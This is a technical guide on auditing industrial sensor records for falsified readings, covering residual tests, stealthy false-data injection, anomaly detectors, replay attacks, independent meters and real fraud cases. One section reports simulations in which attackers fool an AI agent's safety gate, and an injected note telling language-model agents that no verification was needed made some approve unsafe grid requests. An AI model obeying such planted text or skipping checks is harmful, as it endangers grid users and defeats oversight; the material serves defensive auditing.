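The chi-square test shows whether the readings had to be adjusted too far to fit the physical laws. The auditor divides each residual by its meter's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. With *m* readings and *n* unknowns, readings with only ordinary meter error give a total that follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Here *m* − *n* is 1 and the total is 17.8. Chance alone produces a total above 3.84 in 5 per cent of cases and above 10.83 in 0.1 per cent, so the readings fail at both limits. An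 auditor who tests every hour of a year should use the stricter limit, because the looser one would give about 440 false alarms instead of about nine.

To find the faulty meter, engineers divide each residual by the standard deviation it should have if all the readings are genuine, and suspect the meter with the largest result. With only three readings, this can't identify the faulty meter, because all three results are 4.2. Adding a second level sensor helps, and the table shows the results if it measures a gain of 76 cubic metres, close to the true 80.

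| Reading | One false reading (m³) | Scaled residual | Two false readings (m³) | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 500 | 2.3 | 500 | 1.9 |
| Outflow | 420 | 2.3 | 480 (false) | 1.9 |
| First level sensor | 20 (false) | 7.4 | 20 (false) | 6.2 |
| Second level sensor | 76 | 6.1 | 76 | 7.3 |

When one reading is false, the test correctly picks the first level sensor, and the other three readings agree after the auditor removes it. When two readings are false, the test picks the second level sensor, which is accurate, and removing it leaves both false readings in a record that balances perfectly. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) note in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that engineers had known about this weakness for years and had developed more elaborate methods for several related errors.

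The auditor should therefore never delete a reading based on this test alone. It is safer to report which readings conflict and then inspect the instruments.

### Errors that leave no residual

Liu and colleagues showed that all these methods have a common limit. Suppose somebody adds a list of errors *a* to the readings, and *a* happens to equal *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. The state estimate then moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residuals are

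(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The two *Hc* terms cancel, so the residuals do not change. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones also pass, however large *c* is. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) derives the same result and links it to which sensors are needed to calculate a network's state.

In the reservoir example, the true inflow, outflow and gain were 500, 420 and 80, and the two false readings raised the outflow by 60 and lowered the gain by 60. The meters would have shown the same changes if the outflow really had been 60 higher, so no calculation based only on those three readings can reject the false record.

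Adding meters gives limited protection against false readings. In simulations of a standard test network with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that false readings from only 10 meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one part of the state estimate. They stress that an outsider would need to know the network's configuration and be able to alter particular readings. An operator under audit already knows the configuration and may control the meters, so these obstacles offer the auditor little reassurance.

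The 2009 proof used a simplified, linear model of the grid. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the argument to the full nonlinear equations for alternating current. In this model, the combinations of readings that physics allows form a curved surface. A residual test measures how far a set of readings lies from this surface, so it can't reliably distinguish false readings close to the surface from genuine ones. The same applies to machine-learning detectors that measure this distance, because the limit comes from the network and its meters rather than from the detector.

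Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, runs a non-nuclear test loop that circulates liquid sodium to imitate part of a nuclear reactor's cooling system. In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) altered recorded temperatures from a heat exchanger in the loop. A standard heat-exchange calculation exposed the change when they added 5 °C and some noise to one thermometer's readings, but its result barely changed when they made two thermometers' readings drift together.

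The record also showed a heater on the pipe still on when the reported temperature was well above its switch-off point. Blakely and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a sign of an attack, since after an ordinary sensor fault the controller responds to the wrong temperature. But they had altered a recording, so the real heater had responded to the true temperature. If somebody had falsified the signal before it reached the controller, the heater would have switched off and the record would have looked like an ordinary fault. An auditor can use a mismatch between readings and commands as evidence of a false record, but shouldn't treat a match as evidence that nobody tampered with the sensor.

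For a reservoir that passes its balance all year, the auditor could write:

The 2025 readings satisfy the reservoir's water balance within the meters' stated errors, so a large change in one reading alone is unlikely. The balance does not rule out matching errors in two readings or a similar percentage error in both flow meters.

### How many false sensors an auditor can correct

If the auditor could be sure that only a few sensors were false, they might be able to recover the true values from the rest. Secure state estimation theory gives an exact condition for this. A system is observable if its state can be calculated from its sensor readings. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), and ignoring measurement noise, the true state can be recovered despite any *s* false sensors only if the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors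 are removed.

A pipe with two meters illustrates why the number is 2*s* and not *s*. If one meter reads 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the other 1,100, the auditor knows that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which. Correcting one false meter requires that the flow still be calculable after any two are removed, which is impossible with only two meters. Three meters that read 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100 are enough if at most one is false, because at least one of the two that agree must be correct.

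Four meters don't allow the auditor to correct two false ones. If they read 1,000, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,100, either pair could be honest. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) makes this point for any even number of sensors of which half are false. For meters that all measure the same quantity, the limits are:

| Meters | False meters that always cause a disagreement | False meters the auditor can correct |
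|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Up to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Up to 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Up to 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Up to 4 | 2 |

The proof for more complicated systems uses the same idea. If two different states look identical to all but 2*s* of the sensors, half of those 2*s* sensors could show the first state and half the second. Either half could be false, so the auditor cannot tell which state is real. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) uses this argument for a class of nonlinear systems. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that the same condition applies to error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that a few damaged ones can be repaired.

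*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves that, for linear systems, an auditor must meet the same requirements to identify the false sensors as to recover the true values.

The rule also explains the results for the reservoir. With an inflow meter, an outflow meter and one level sensor, the auditor can calculate both flows from any two readings but not from one. The auditor can therefore detect a single false reading but not correct it, which is why all three scaled residuals were equal. The second level sensor allowed the auditor to identify a false level reading. If one of the flow meters had been false, the second level sensor wouldn't have shown which one. Adding a second outflow meter would allow the auditor to tell, because any three of the five readings would be enough to calculate both flows.

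The preprint *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) argues for a weaker condition, under which the state can be correctable even when half or more of the sensors are false. But the theorem it relies on guarantees only that the true state is one of a set of candidates. For the four meters above, that set would contain both 1,000 and 1,100, and the auditor would still have to choose between them, so the 2*s* rule remains the safer guide.

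Justifying the value of *s* is the hard part in an audit, because the readings can't show how many sensors are false. Two of three meters can agree with each other and both be wrong. The auditor has to justify *s* based on how the equipment is set up. Three flow meters wired to one PLC offer little protection if a single change to its scale settings alters all three readings. If the operator could have changed every reading in the record, *s* is the total number of sensors and the rule gives no protection.

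### Detectors that learn from past readings

Many processes have too few sensors for a mass balance, or involve relationships that nobody has written down as equations. Software can instead learn the normal pattern of readings from past data and flag deviations. This uses more information than a physical balance, so it can flag an outflow of 480 cubic metres an hour that is physically possible but very unusual at three in the morning.

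Blakely and colleagues compared four such methods on data from the sodium loop. They trained each one on unaltered readings and tested it on copies they had changed in 12 ways at five levels of severity, for 243 experiments in total. They scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a method rates an altered sample as more suspicious than a normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

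| Method | What it looks for | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | Sudden changes in a reading's behaviour | 0.785 |
| Forecasting network | Readings that differ from its prediction | 0.636 |
| Dependency check | Broken correlations between sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | Readings it can't compress and reconstruct well | 0.580 |

The researchers did little tuning and regard these scores as a lower bound. More severe changes were often no easier to detect, perhaps because the severity levels were too similar. The average also obscures some failures. When the researchers rounded the readings and added noise, change-point detection sometimes scored below 0.5 because the altered data looked calmer than the real data.

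An auditor also can't tell from an AUC how many false alarms to expect. Blakely's follow-up work addresses this in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a set of slides hosted by Sandia National Laboratories. The slides set out a study of changes that stay within a process's physical limits. The concern was that altered readings might each look acceptable but add up to a significant change. The slides describe 134 days of readings at 30-second intervals and four severity levels: within normal variation, outside it but physically possible, close to the limits, and beyond them.

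In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, published in October, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a sodium loop with 143 data channels and a widely used chemical plant simulation with 53. He set each detector to flag at most 0.1 per cent of normal samples, which allows about three false alarms a day at one sample every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of altered samples that the best detector in each group flagged at the second severity level. The classical group uses older statistical methods.

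| Change to the data | Classical, real loop | Neural, real loop | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with gaps | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Small, plausible setpoint changes | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Related readings moved together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Control loop made unstable | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Lost precision and added noise | 100% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
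| Artificial oscillation in flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classical results, which look excellent, use the best of four detectors for each row, chosen after the fact. An auditor who had to choose one beforehand would do worse. Change-point detection, which led the 2025 comparison, performed no better than chance on the real loop when Blakely shifted related readings by a constant amount, because it measures only how readings change from one moment to the next. The auditor therefore needs at least two detectors that measure different things.

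The best detectors caught readings that moved together, even though consistent errors are proven to leave no residual. These detectors compare readings with the loop's history as well as with each other, and the changes went outside its past behaviour. A smaller change that stayed within normal variation would be harder to find.

Results on the simulator were a poor guide to performance on the real loop. The neural detectors caught all the drift on the simulator but only a tenth of it on the real loop. The detectors' ranking carried over somewhat better, although about 22 per cent of pairs swapped places. An auditor shouldn't accept a vendor's detection rate unless the vendor measured it at the plant in question. Even Blakely's figures may not hold for later periods, because he tested the detectors on altered copies of periods that were also in their training data.

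The limit allows about three false alarms a day, or about 1,050 a year. If somebody falsified a single hour of readings that year, or 120 samples, and the detector caught every one, only about a tenth of the year's alarms would be real. A single alarm is therefore not evidence of tampering, though a cluster of alarms deserves attention.

### Results from water and grid data

Most tests on water systems use the Singapore testbed, which has six treatment stages. Its public dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of physical rules that software extracted from the testbed's historical data. The rules flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. They missed attacks on stages without meters and changes smaller than normal fluctuations. A utility that finds no violations of such rules may still have been attacked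 several times.

A detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.832 on the same testbed and 0.615 on a related one for water distribution. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of altered samples the detector catches. Part of the difference comes from three of the 15 attacks on the distribution testbed, which changed readings by less than one standard deviation of normal noise. A detector that uses only those readings probably couldn't find these attacks reliably.

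F1 alone doesn't give the false-alarm rate. A score of 0.615 could mean that precision and recall are both 61.5 per cent, or that 90 per cent of alarms are real but the detector misses more than half of the altered samples. An auditor should ask for both precision and recall.

The scoring rule can affect a detector's reported score more than the choice of detector does. *SRLR* (2025) tested several detectors on a system that adjusts power generation to hold the grid's frequency steady. One of them, OmniAnomaly, had 93 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision, so four in ten of the samples it flagged were normal. Its F1 score was 0.72. Under a common alternative called point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any part of it, the score rose to 0.99.

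Crediting the missed samples can't explain all of this, because there were so few that precision could only have risen to about 62 per cent, not 97. The researchers probably also used a stricter alarm threshold for the adjusted score, since one alarm per attack was now enough. Point adjustment is reasonable for judging whether an attack occurred, but it overstates how well a detector identifies which readings are false. An auditor needs to identify those readings to exclude them from a savings calculation.

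All these detectors also treat any false readings in their training data as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that researchers had not compared a broad range of detectors under this kind of contamination, so it was unclear whether the detectors that performed best on clean data would still perform best. The auditor should find out who chose the training period and, if possible, check its readings against another source first.

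### Replayed readings

The detectors did worst against the simplest change, in which Blakely replaced current readings with earlier ones from the same process. No group flagged any of the altered samples, on the real loop or the simulator. The replayed readings had all been genuine, so they had the right noise and correlations and had been normal when first recorded.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Ahmed and Zhou recount that it took over industrial controllers and replayed recorded sensor data while it damaged the centrifuges.

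A replay can pass a mass balance for the same reason. If somebody substitutes last Tuesday's inflow, outflow and level for today's, the three readings still agree, because they were all measured at the reservoir during the same hour. Replaying only one would probably cause a conflict, unless conditions were almost the same on both days. The sodium loop ran in a steady state nearly all the time, so its earlier readings closely resembled its current ones. Demand on a water network is higher in the morning than at night, so a replay from the wrong hour might stand out more.

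An auditor has the full archive, which a detector that watches readings as they arrive does not, and can find replays with the same search for repeated sequences that finds copied hours. The search works only if the original is still in the archive and nobody has changed the copy. The auditor can also check whether the record shows events that other people documented, such as a storm that muddied the river or a burst main that flooded a street.

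## Measuring with instruments the audited system cannot alter

False readings can satisfy every physical law if someone changed them consistently or replayed them from an earlier day. To find such errors, the auditor needs a measurement for which the instrument, the channel that carries the readings and the record that stores them are all independent. An accurate instrument is of little use if plant staff can edit its readings in a spreadsheet before sending them to the auditor.

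### Who controls the instrument, the channel and the record

The auditor of the hypothetical treatment plant can compare the plant's meters with several other sources:

| Source | Who controls the instrument | Who controls the channel | Who controls the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable reference instrument | The auditor | The auditor, who reads it on site | The auditor | It covers only the visit |
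| Laboratory sample | The laboratory | Whoever fills, labels and carries the bottle | The laboratory, which the utility may be paying | It covers one place at one moment |
| Electricity supplier's billing meter | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier | It usually gives one total for the whole site |
| Customers' meters | Usually the utility | Usually the utility | Usually the utility | The utility could alter them |
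| Neighbouring operator's meter | The neighbour | The neighbour | The neighbour | It exists only where the two networks meet |

A portable flow meter gives the auditor the most control. One common type clamps onto the outside of a pipe and times pulses of sound through the water, so it can be fitted without cutting the pipe or touching the plant's wiring. The auditor should choose where to fit it, because readings are poor near a bend and misleading if some of the water flows through another pipe. The meter measures flow only while it is attached, so it can't show how much water flowed last year.

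Billing meters cover past years, and an electricity supplier has no reason to understate a plant's consumption because it charges for every kilowatt-hour. Customers' meters are a good check on an AI vendor that has no access to them, but not on the utility that owns them.

Two operators often measure the same flow where their networks meet. In Germany, for example, four companies run the national transmission grid and hundreds of municipal utilities run the local networks. *Securing Smart Grids Through an Incentive Mechanism for Blockchain-Based Data Sharing* (2022) points out that operators can fully use the overlap between their meters only if they share data. It distinguishes redundant meters from critical ones, whose readings no other meter can replace. An auditor who obtains the neighbouring operator's readings may be able to check a meter that looked critical from one company's data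 alone. The comparison is most convincing when one company sells to the other, because the seller would gain from overstating the flow and the buyer from understating it.

An outside laboratory can also falsify results, so laboratory samples may be less independent than they look. EPA Office of Inspector General's *CEO among those guilty of falsifying wastewater test results* (2026) reports that the chief executive of a Texas laboratory and two other people pleaded guilty in June 2026 over changed wastewater results. For about three years, the changes made treatment plants appear to meet their limits for ammonia, phosphorus and E. coli.

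A laboratory can also correctly analyze a sample taken from the wrong place. *Former Garden Plain Water Operator Sentenced for Making False Report* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas) describes how the former operator in Garden Plain, Kansas, passed off samples from the treatment plant as samples from other places. Paperwork may not reveal this. A sample collector in Trenton, New Jersey, faces charges of submitting false results together with false chain-of-custody forms, which record who handled each bottle (New Jersey Attorney General's Office, *Trenton Water Works Employee Charged with Failing to Collect Samples*, 2025). Since the alleged falsification, the city has added GPS tracking to its oversight of sampling (Gusciora, *Statement from Mayor W. Reed Gusciora on Trenton Water Works*, 2024).

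The auditor should therefore fill and seal the bottles in person, split some samples between two laboratories, and include a few bottles whose contents the auditor already knows.

### Calibration and drift

The auditor's reference instrument can be wrong too. It needs a recent calibration against a known standard, preferably before and after the audit, because a knock in transit can change its readings.

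Suppose the plant's flow meter shows 1,100 cubic metres an hour and the portable one shows 1,000. If their standard errors are 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, the difference has a standard error of

√(5.5² + 15²) ≈ 16 cubic metres an hour.

The gap of 100 is about six times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the plant's meter had shown 1,020, the gap would have been only 1.3 times the standard error. This portable meter can therefore detect a 10 per cent error but not a 2 per cent one. Repeating the comparison would not remove a constant calibration error.

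The auditor should take the comparison readings before anyone cleans or adjusts the plant's meter. Otherwise a technician can correct the meter that morning, and the auditor will not be able to tell from the comparison whether the previous year's readings were accurate.

Even a good comparison does not show when the error developed. Suppose the plant's meter was correct on 1 January 2024 and reads 5 per cent high on 31 December 2025. If the error grew steadily, it averaged 1.25 per cent in 2024 and 3.75 per cent in 2025, which would create a false saving of about 2.4 per cent in electricity per cubic metre. If the whole error appeared at the start of 2025, the false saving would be 4.8 per cent. If it appeared in the last week of 2025, there would be almost none. The auditor can narrow this range only with comparisons from dates in between, so a plant that wants to prove a saving should have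 an outsider check the meter every few months.

### When an AI agent and its checker share false readings

Like GridAnchor, some other designs for grid control use a separate program, called a gate, to check an AI agent's proposals. The gate appears to give a second opinion. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested what happens when the gate and the agent use the same false readings. The paper is a single-author preprint based entirely on simulation, so it is better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often they would fail on a real network.

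Xia simulated a standard test network with 123 connection points and added 26 solar installations with a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. One copy of the network represented the real grid, which neither the agent nor the gate could access. The operator's copy relied on company records, a few network sensors, demand forecasts, and telemetry that the solar inverters sent through their vendors' cloud services.

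In each case, the agent asked to raise the output limits of two to five solar installations, which raises the voltage nearby. A request was unsafe if it would push any voltage on the real grid outside the permitted range, whose upper limit is 1.05 times the nominal value. Xia generated 1,654 requests close to that limit. The safe ones would have raised the highest voltage to between 1.040 and 1.0495 times nominal, and the unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065 times nominal.

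The simulated attacker controlled all the inverters' telemetry and knew the operator's model. It chose false values that made an unsafe request look safe while disturbing the residual tests as little as possible.

These values were easy to find because inverter telemetry has a large influence on the state estimate. If somebody changes reading *i* by an amount *a*, that reading's own residual changes by only

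(1 − *ℓ*ᵢ)*a*,

where *ℓ*ᵢ, the reading's leverage, is the *i*th diagonal entry of *HK*, and *K* is the matrix that turns the readings into the state estimate. A leverage close to 1 means that the other readings hardly constrain this one, so the estimate simply follows it. In Xia's network, the median value of 1 − *ℓ* for the inverters' power readings was 0.010. A false change of 100 kilowatts would therefore typically add only about 1 kilowatt to its own residual. Little else could contradict the inverters, because most information about customers' demand came from forecasts with a standard error of 30 per cent.

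In one version of the attack, the total that the chi-square test examines rose by a median of 0.9, but triggering an alarm would have taken a rise of about 30. The conventional gate approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests across the attacker's best choices.

### Three rules for using independent meters

Xia's alternative gate also reads the voltage at four customers' smart meters, which the attacker can't alter. It follows three rules.

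The audit recalculates the safety claim from the meter reading instead of checking whether the reading matches the state estimate. Suppose the state estimate puts the voltage at 1.040 and the model predicts a rise of 0.008. The result, 1.048, is within the 1.05 limit. But if a customer's meter reads 1.046, the same rise gives 1.054 and the request fails. A test that only compared 1.046 with 1.040 might have let the request through, because the difference is about twice the meter's standard error and could be due to chance.

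When the gate chooses meters and predicts the voltage rise, it also avoids using quantities the attacker can influence. It picks the meters where the action should raise the voltage most. If it picked those with the highest estimated voltage, the attacker could lower the estimate at the critical point and keep the gate from measuring there.

Finally, the gate tests the model with a bounded probe, which makes only part of the requested change. Suppose the voltage is 1.036 and the model predicts a rise of 0.010, for a safe result of 1.046. Half the change should add 0.005. If the meters show a rise of 0.0075 instead, the full change would add about 0.015 and take the voltage to 1.051. A constant meter error cancels out of the measured rise. The gate probes with half the change if that would be safe even at 1.5 times the predicted response, and otherwise with a quarter.

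The table shows how several gates performed under attack and how many safe requests they rejected when nobody had altered the data:

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional gate with residual tests | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
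| Second reading from the inverters' own channel, compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Four customer meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Four customer meters, used to recalculate the voltage | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same recalculation, followed by a probe | 3.1% | 22% |

The attack results are based on 147 unsafe requests, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the last gate's 3.1 per cent unsafe approval rate is 1.3 to 7.3 per cent. The gate's false rejections are a real drawback, but Xia placed every safe request within 1 per cent of the limit. The recalculation alone rejected 56 per cent of safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those furthest from it. Using 16 meters cut unsafe approvals to 0.2 per cent but raised false rejections to 37 per cent, because each extra meter adds another chance that a measurement error will push a reading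 over the limit.

When Xia fed the four meters into the state estimator as additional readings, the gate still approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 per cent for the direct recalculation. Both methods had a target of rejecting 10 per cent of safe requests. The estimator blended the meters' untampered readings with the false telemetry, which removed a median of only 16 per cent of the attacker's shift. In the earlier example, that would move the estimate from 1.040 to 1.041, and the request would still pass at 1.049.

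Setting the estimator to treat all inverter telemetry as unreliable lowered its unsafe approvals to 10 per cent, but this requires knowing beforehand which channel is unreliable. When the attacker controlled only the requesting installations' telemetry, this estimator did better than the direct recalculation. An auditor with many good readings and only a few doubtful ones may therefore still prefer to combine them.

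### Attacks adapted to the new gate

Xia then let the attacker design an attack for each gate. During development, a serious weakness appeared in how the model predicted the voltage rise. The model calculated how much power an inverter could add by subtracting its reported output from its rated maximum. If a 100-kilowatt inverter producing 20 kilowatts reported 95, the model allowed for an increase of at most 5 kilowatts, when the true increase could be 80. False reports of this kind got 87 per cent of unsafe requests past the gate that used the meters and the probe.

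Xia closed the gap by calculating the increase from the output limits the operator had set. With this change, the adapted attacks got 20 per cent of unsafe requests past the new gate and 78 per cent past the estimator that used the same four meters. These figures come from 143 unsafe requests that Xia had not used to develop the attacks. The attacker chose from only 18 candidate attacks per case, so one who tried more might get more than 20 per cent past the new gate.

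Independent meters also can't correct every mistake in the company's records. If the records put a solar installation on the wrong phase of the three-phase network, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wires. The check uses the same records to assign each customer meter to a phase, so the mistake affects it too. With such errors, the conventional gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the new gate approved 12 per cent. An auditor should therefore check which phase each installation and meter is actually connected to, as well as the readings.

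The smart meters would be weaker evidence in an audit of the power company itself than in this experiment, because the company usually owns them.

### Trials with language-model agents

Xia tested whether an AI agent would notice the false data without a gate by giving three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) access to the state estimator, the network model, the smart meters and the probe. Every tool result carried a label showing where its data came from. The 1,500 trials used 150 simulated cases.

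Xia had expected the agents to fail as the conventional gate did, but they didn't. They read the smart meters in 89 to 100 per cent of trials without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified telemetry caused a violation. They were also cautious with good requests, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the safe solar output. A simple script that trusted the estimate but had to pass the new gate released 96 per cent.

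The agents' checking was easy to disrupt. When Xia added a note claiming that no verification was necessary, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, but the note did not sway Opus. Writing the checking rules into the prompt gave no clear improvement when the records had phase errors. Out of 23 unsafe requests for each model, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. Differences this small could be due to chance.

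A gate outside the agents' control worked better. Across all the models, it removed seven violations and added none.

Xia also offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93 per cent of trials and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from requests it had wrongly approved.

These trials tested one family of models, using tools Xia had designed to make checking easy. A utility can't assume that its own agent would look for independent readings, especially if the vendor's software doesn't show where each figure came from.

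### Bounded probes in a water plant

An auditor can expose replayed readings with a bounded probe, because an earlier recording doesn't contain a change the auditor requests today. Suppose the auditor asks the operator to run an extra pump for 12 minutes. At 250 cubic metres an hour, the pump adds 50 cubic metres to a reservoir with a surface area of 400 square metres, so the level should rise 12.5 centimetres more than it otherwise would. The auditor measures the rise with a separate gauge and compares it with the plant's record.

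The separate gauge is necessary because anyone who controls the plant's readings could add the expected rise to a recording. The auditor should also choose the time at random and give as little notice as safety allows.

Because a probe acts on real equipment, it must be small enough to be safe even if the model is wrong. In Xia's main trials, the agents' own probes briefly exceeded the voltage limit in 7 of the 1,027 episodes that included a probe. The plant's operators should therefore approve each probe, and the auditor should count any breach the probe causes as part of the result.

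### How many sensors to check

A large utility may have 400 sensors, and comparing each one with a reference instrument would take months. Checking a random sample is much cheaper. If 20 of the 400 are false and the auditor checks 55, the chance of missing all the false ones is

(380 ÷ 400) × (379 ÷ 399) × … × (326 ÷ 346) ≈ 0.048.

The auditor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The number of checks grows quickly when fewer sensors are false:

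| False sensors among 400 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 55 |
| 10 | 103 |
| 5 | 180 |
| 1 | 380 |

If all 55 checks are clean, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 20 sensors are false, but not that all are genuine. The calculation assumes that checking a false sensor always exposes it. If it does so only 80 per cent of the time, the auditor needs about 70 checks.

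The list has to stay secret until the auditor arrives at each sensor, because an operator who knew it the day before could correct those 55 sensors and leave the rest alone. The auditor can show later that the choice was honest by giving the utility a hash of the list at the start and disclosing the list at the end.

Random checks are a poor way to protect a claim that depends on one or two sensors. The saving in electricity per cubic metre depends only on the flow meter and the electricity meter. A random sample of 55 of the 400 sensors has a 14 per cent chance of including the flow meter, and a dishonest operator would need to falsify only that meter. The auditor should always check both meters, then choose the random sample from the other 398 sensors.

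The auditor can find the sensors that matter most by estimating how much a plausible error in each would change the claimed result. These estimates should come from the agreed formula and not from the readings, which somebody may have falsified. In Xia's simulation, choosing the meters by estimated voltage raised unsafe approvals from 3.2 to 15 per cent.

### US emissions monitoring as a precedent

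Many American power stations already report readings from their own instruments under rules that allow for the possibility that those readings are wrong. Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers the monitors that continuously measure pollution in a power station's chimney. According to J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a monitor must be placed where its readings directly represent the unit's total emissions, and it must pass a relative accuracy test.

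In that test, a testing team measures the same gas with a separate reference method while the monitor is running. For each pair of results, the testers take the difference, and then calculate

relative accuracy = (|average difference| + *c*) ÷ average reference value,

where *c* is a margin for chance variation. Suppose nine pairs have an average reference value of 200 parts per million, an average difference of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. The margin is 2.306 × 6 ÷ √9 ≈ 4.6, so the relative accuracy is 12.6 ÷ 200, or 6.3 per cent. This would meet the usual limit of 10 per cent for sulphur dioxide. A lower figure is better, and a monitor with erratic errors does worse than one with the same average error and steady readings.

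The rules for missing data may be even more useful to an auditor of AI systems. The operator has to fill every gap with a substitute value, and the values get harsher as the monitor becomes less reliable. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the government's online text of the regulation, sets these values for sulphur dioxide once a monitor is past its initial period:

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Substitute value |
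|---|---|
| At least 95% | For gaps up to 24 hours, the average of the hours before and after. For longer gaps, that average or the 90th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | The same average for gaps up to 8 hours. For longer gaps, that average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to under 90% | The highest value in the previous 720 valid hours |
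| Under 80% | The highest concentration the unit could potentially emit |

Suppose a monitor fails for 30 hours. The hours before and after average 150 parts per million, the 90th percentile is 210 and the recent maximum is 320. An operator with 96 per cent availability has to report 210 for each missing hour, and one with 85 per cent has to report 320, unless they use a certified backup monitor or a reference method. These higher values give a power station a good reason to keep its monitors running, although one with a good record could lose one day of high readings and report the average of the hours on either side.

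An agreement on auditing savings could copy this idea. It might allow the auditor to interpolate over short gaps but treat every hour in a long gap as having no saving.

If a monitor fails an audit, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can withdraw its certification. The certification rules in the eCFR then require the operator to repair, adjust or replace the monitor and pass the tests again.

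### Berkshire Power: monitors corrected for the test

A gas-fired power station in Massachusetts passed two of these annual tests while it was falsifying its emissions data. According to *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2016), from January 2009 staff at the 252-megawatt plant set its oxygen monitor to read about 0.5 percentage points too low and its nitrogen oxide monitor to read about 0.5 parts per million too low.

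The false oxygen reading mattered because emissions calculations correct for how much air has diluted the exhaust. The standard correction makes the result proportional to 1 ÷ (20.9 − *O*), where *O* is the oxygen percentage. If the true value was 15 and the monitor showed 14.5, the calculated emissions would be 5.9 ÷ 6.4 of the correct figure, or about 8 per cent too low.

In July 2009, just before the annual accuracy test, a manager told a technician to set the monitors back to their correct values. An outside company did the test under the supervision of state officials, and the monitors passed. Soon after, the technician falsified the readings again. The staff did the same in 2010. They also learned to remove the larger adjustments during the daily calibration and restore them afterwards.

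The reference instruments, the testers and the officials were independent of the plant, but the plant's staff knew when each test was coming. A surprise test would have been much more likely to catch them. An auditor with the complete record could also look for readings that jumped just before each test and jumped back just after, or for changes to the monitor's settings on those dates.

None of the tests exposed the scheme. The company that employed the plant's staff took the lead in disclosing it to state and federal regulators, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead*, 2016). The plant's owner and its management company agreed to plead guilty.

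### Southern Water: preventing the sample

Southern Water, a company in the south of England, falsified its record by sometimes preventing samplers from collecting samples. Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator for water companies in England and Wales, reported that staff predicted when samplers would visit wastewater plants. Before a visit, they removed wastewater by tanker or recirculated it inside the plant, so that no treated water reached the sampling point.

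This worked because, under the main self-monitoring programme, a visit that found no flow counted as a pass, and the company didn't have to reschedule it. Unlike Part 75, which makes a long gap expensive for the operator, this rule gave a plant that expected to fail a reason to have no flow during the visit. Another sampling programme, under European law, required a new date after a visit with no flow.

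The company found the practice in November 2017 while collecting documents for an information request that Ofwat had sent in June. Its investigators then searched about three million emails and attachments for terms such as "no flow" and "next sample". The messages showed staff planning the empty visits between 2010 and 2017, and some employees felt pressure from senior managers to arrange them.

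Telemetry became useful once the investigators knew what to look for. They compared flow data, tanker records and sampling data around each of 584 visits recorded as having no flow. They judged that staff had very probably staged 99 of these and probably another 71. Counting only the 99 raised the number of plants that failed their permits in 2013–14 from 5 to 11 of 298. Ofwat calculated that the company had avoided £75 million in performance penalties.

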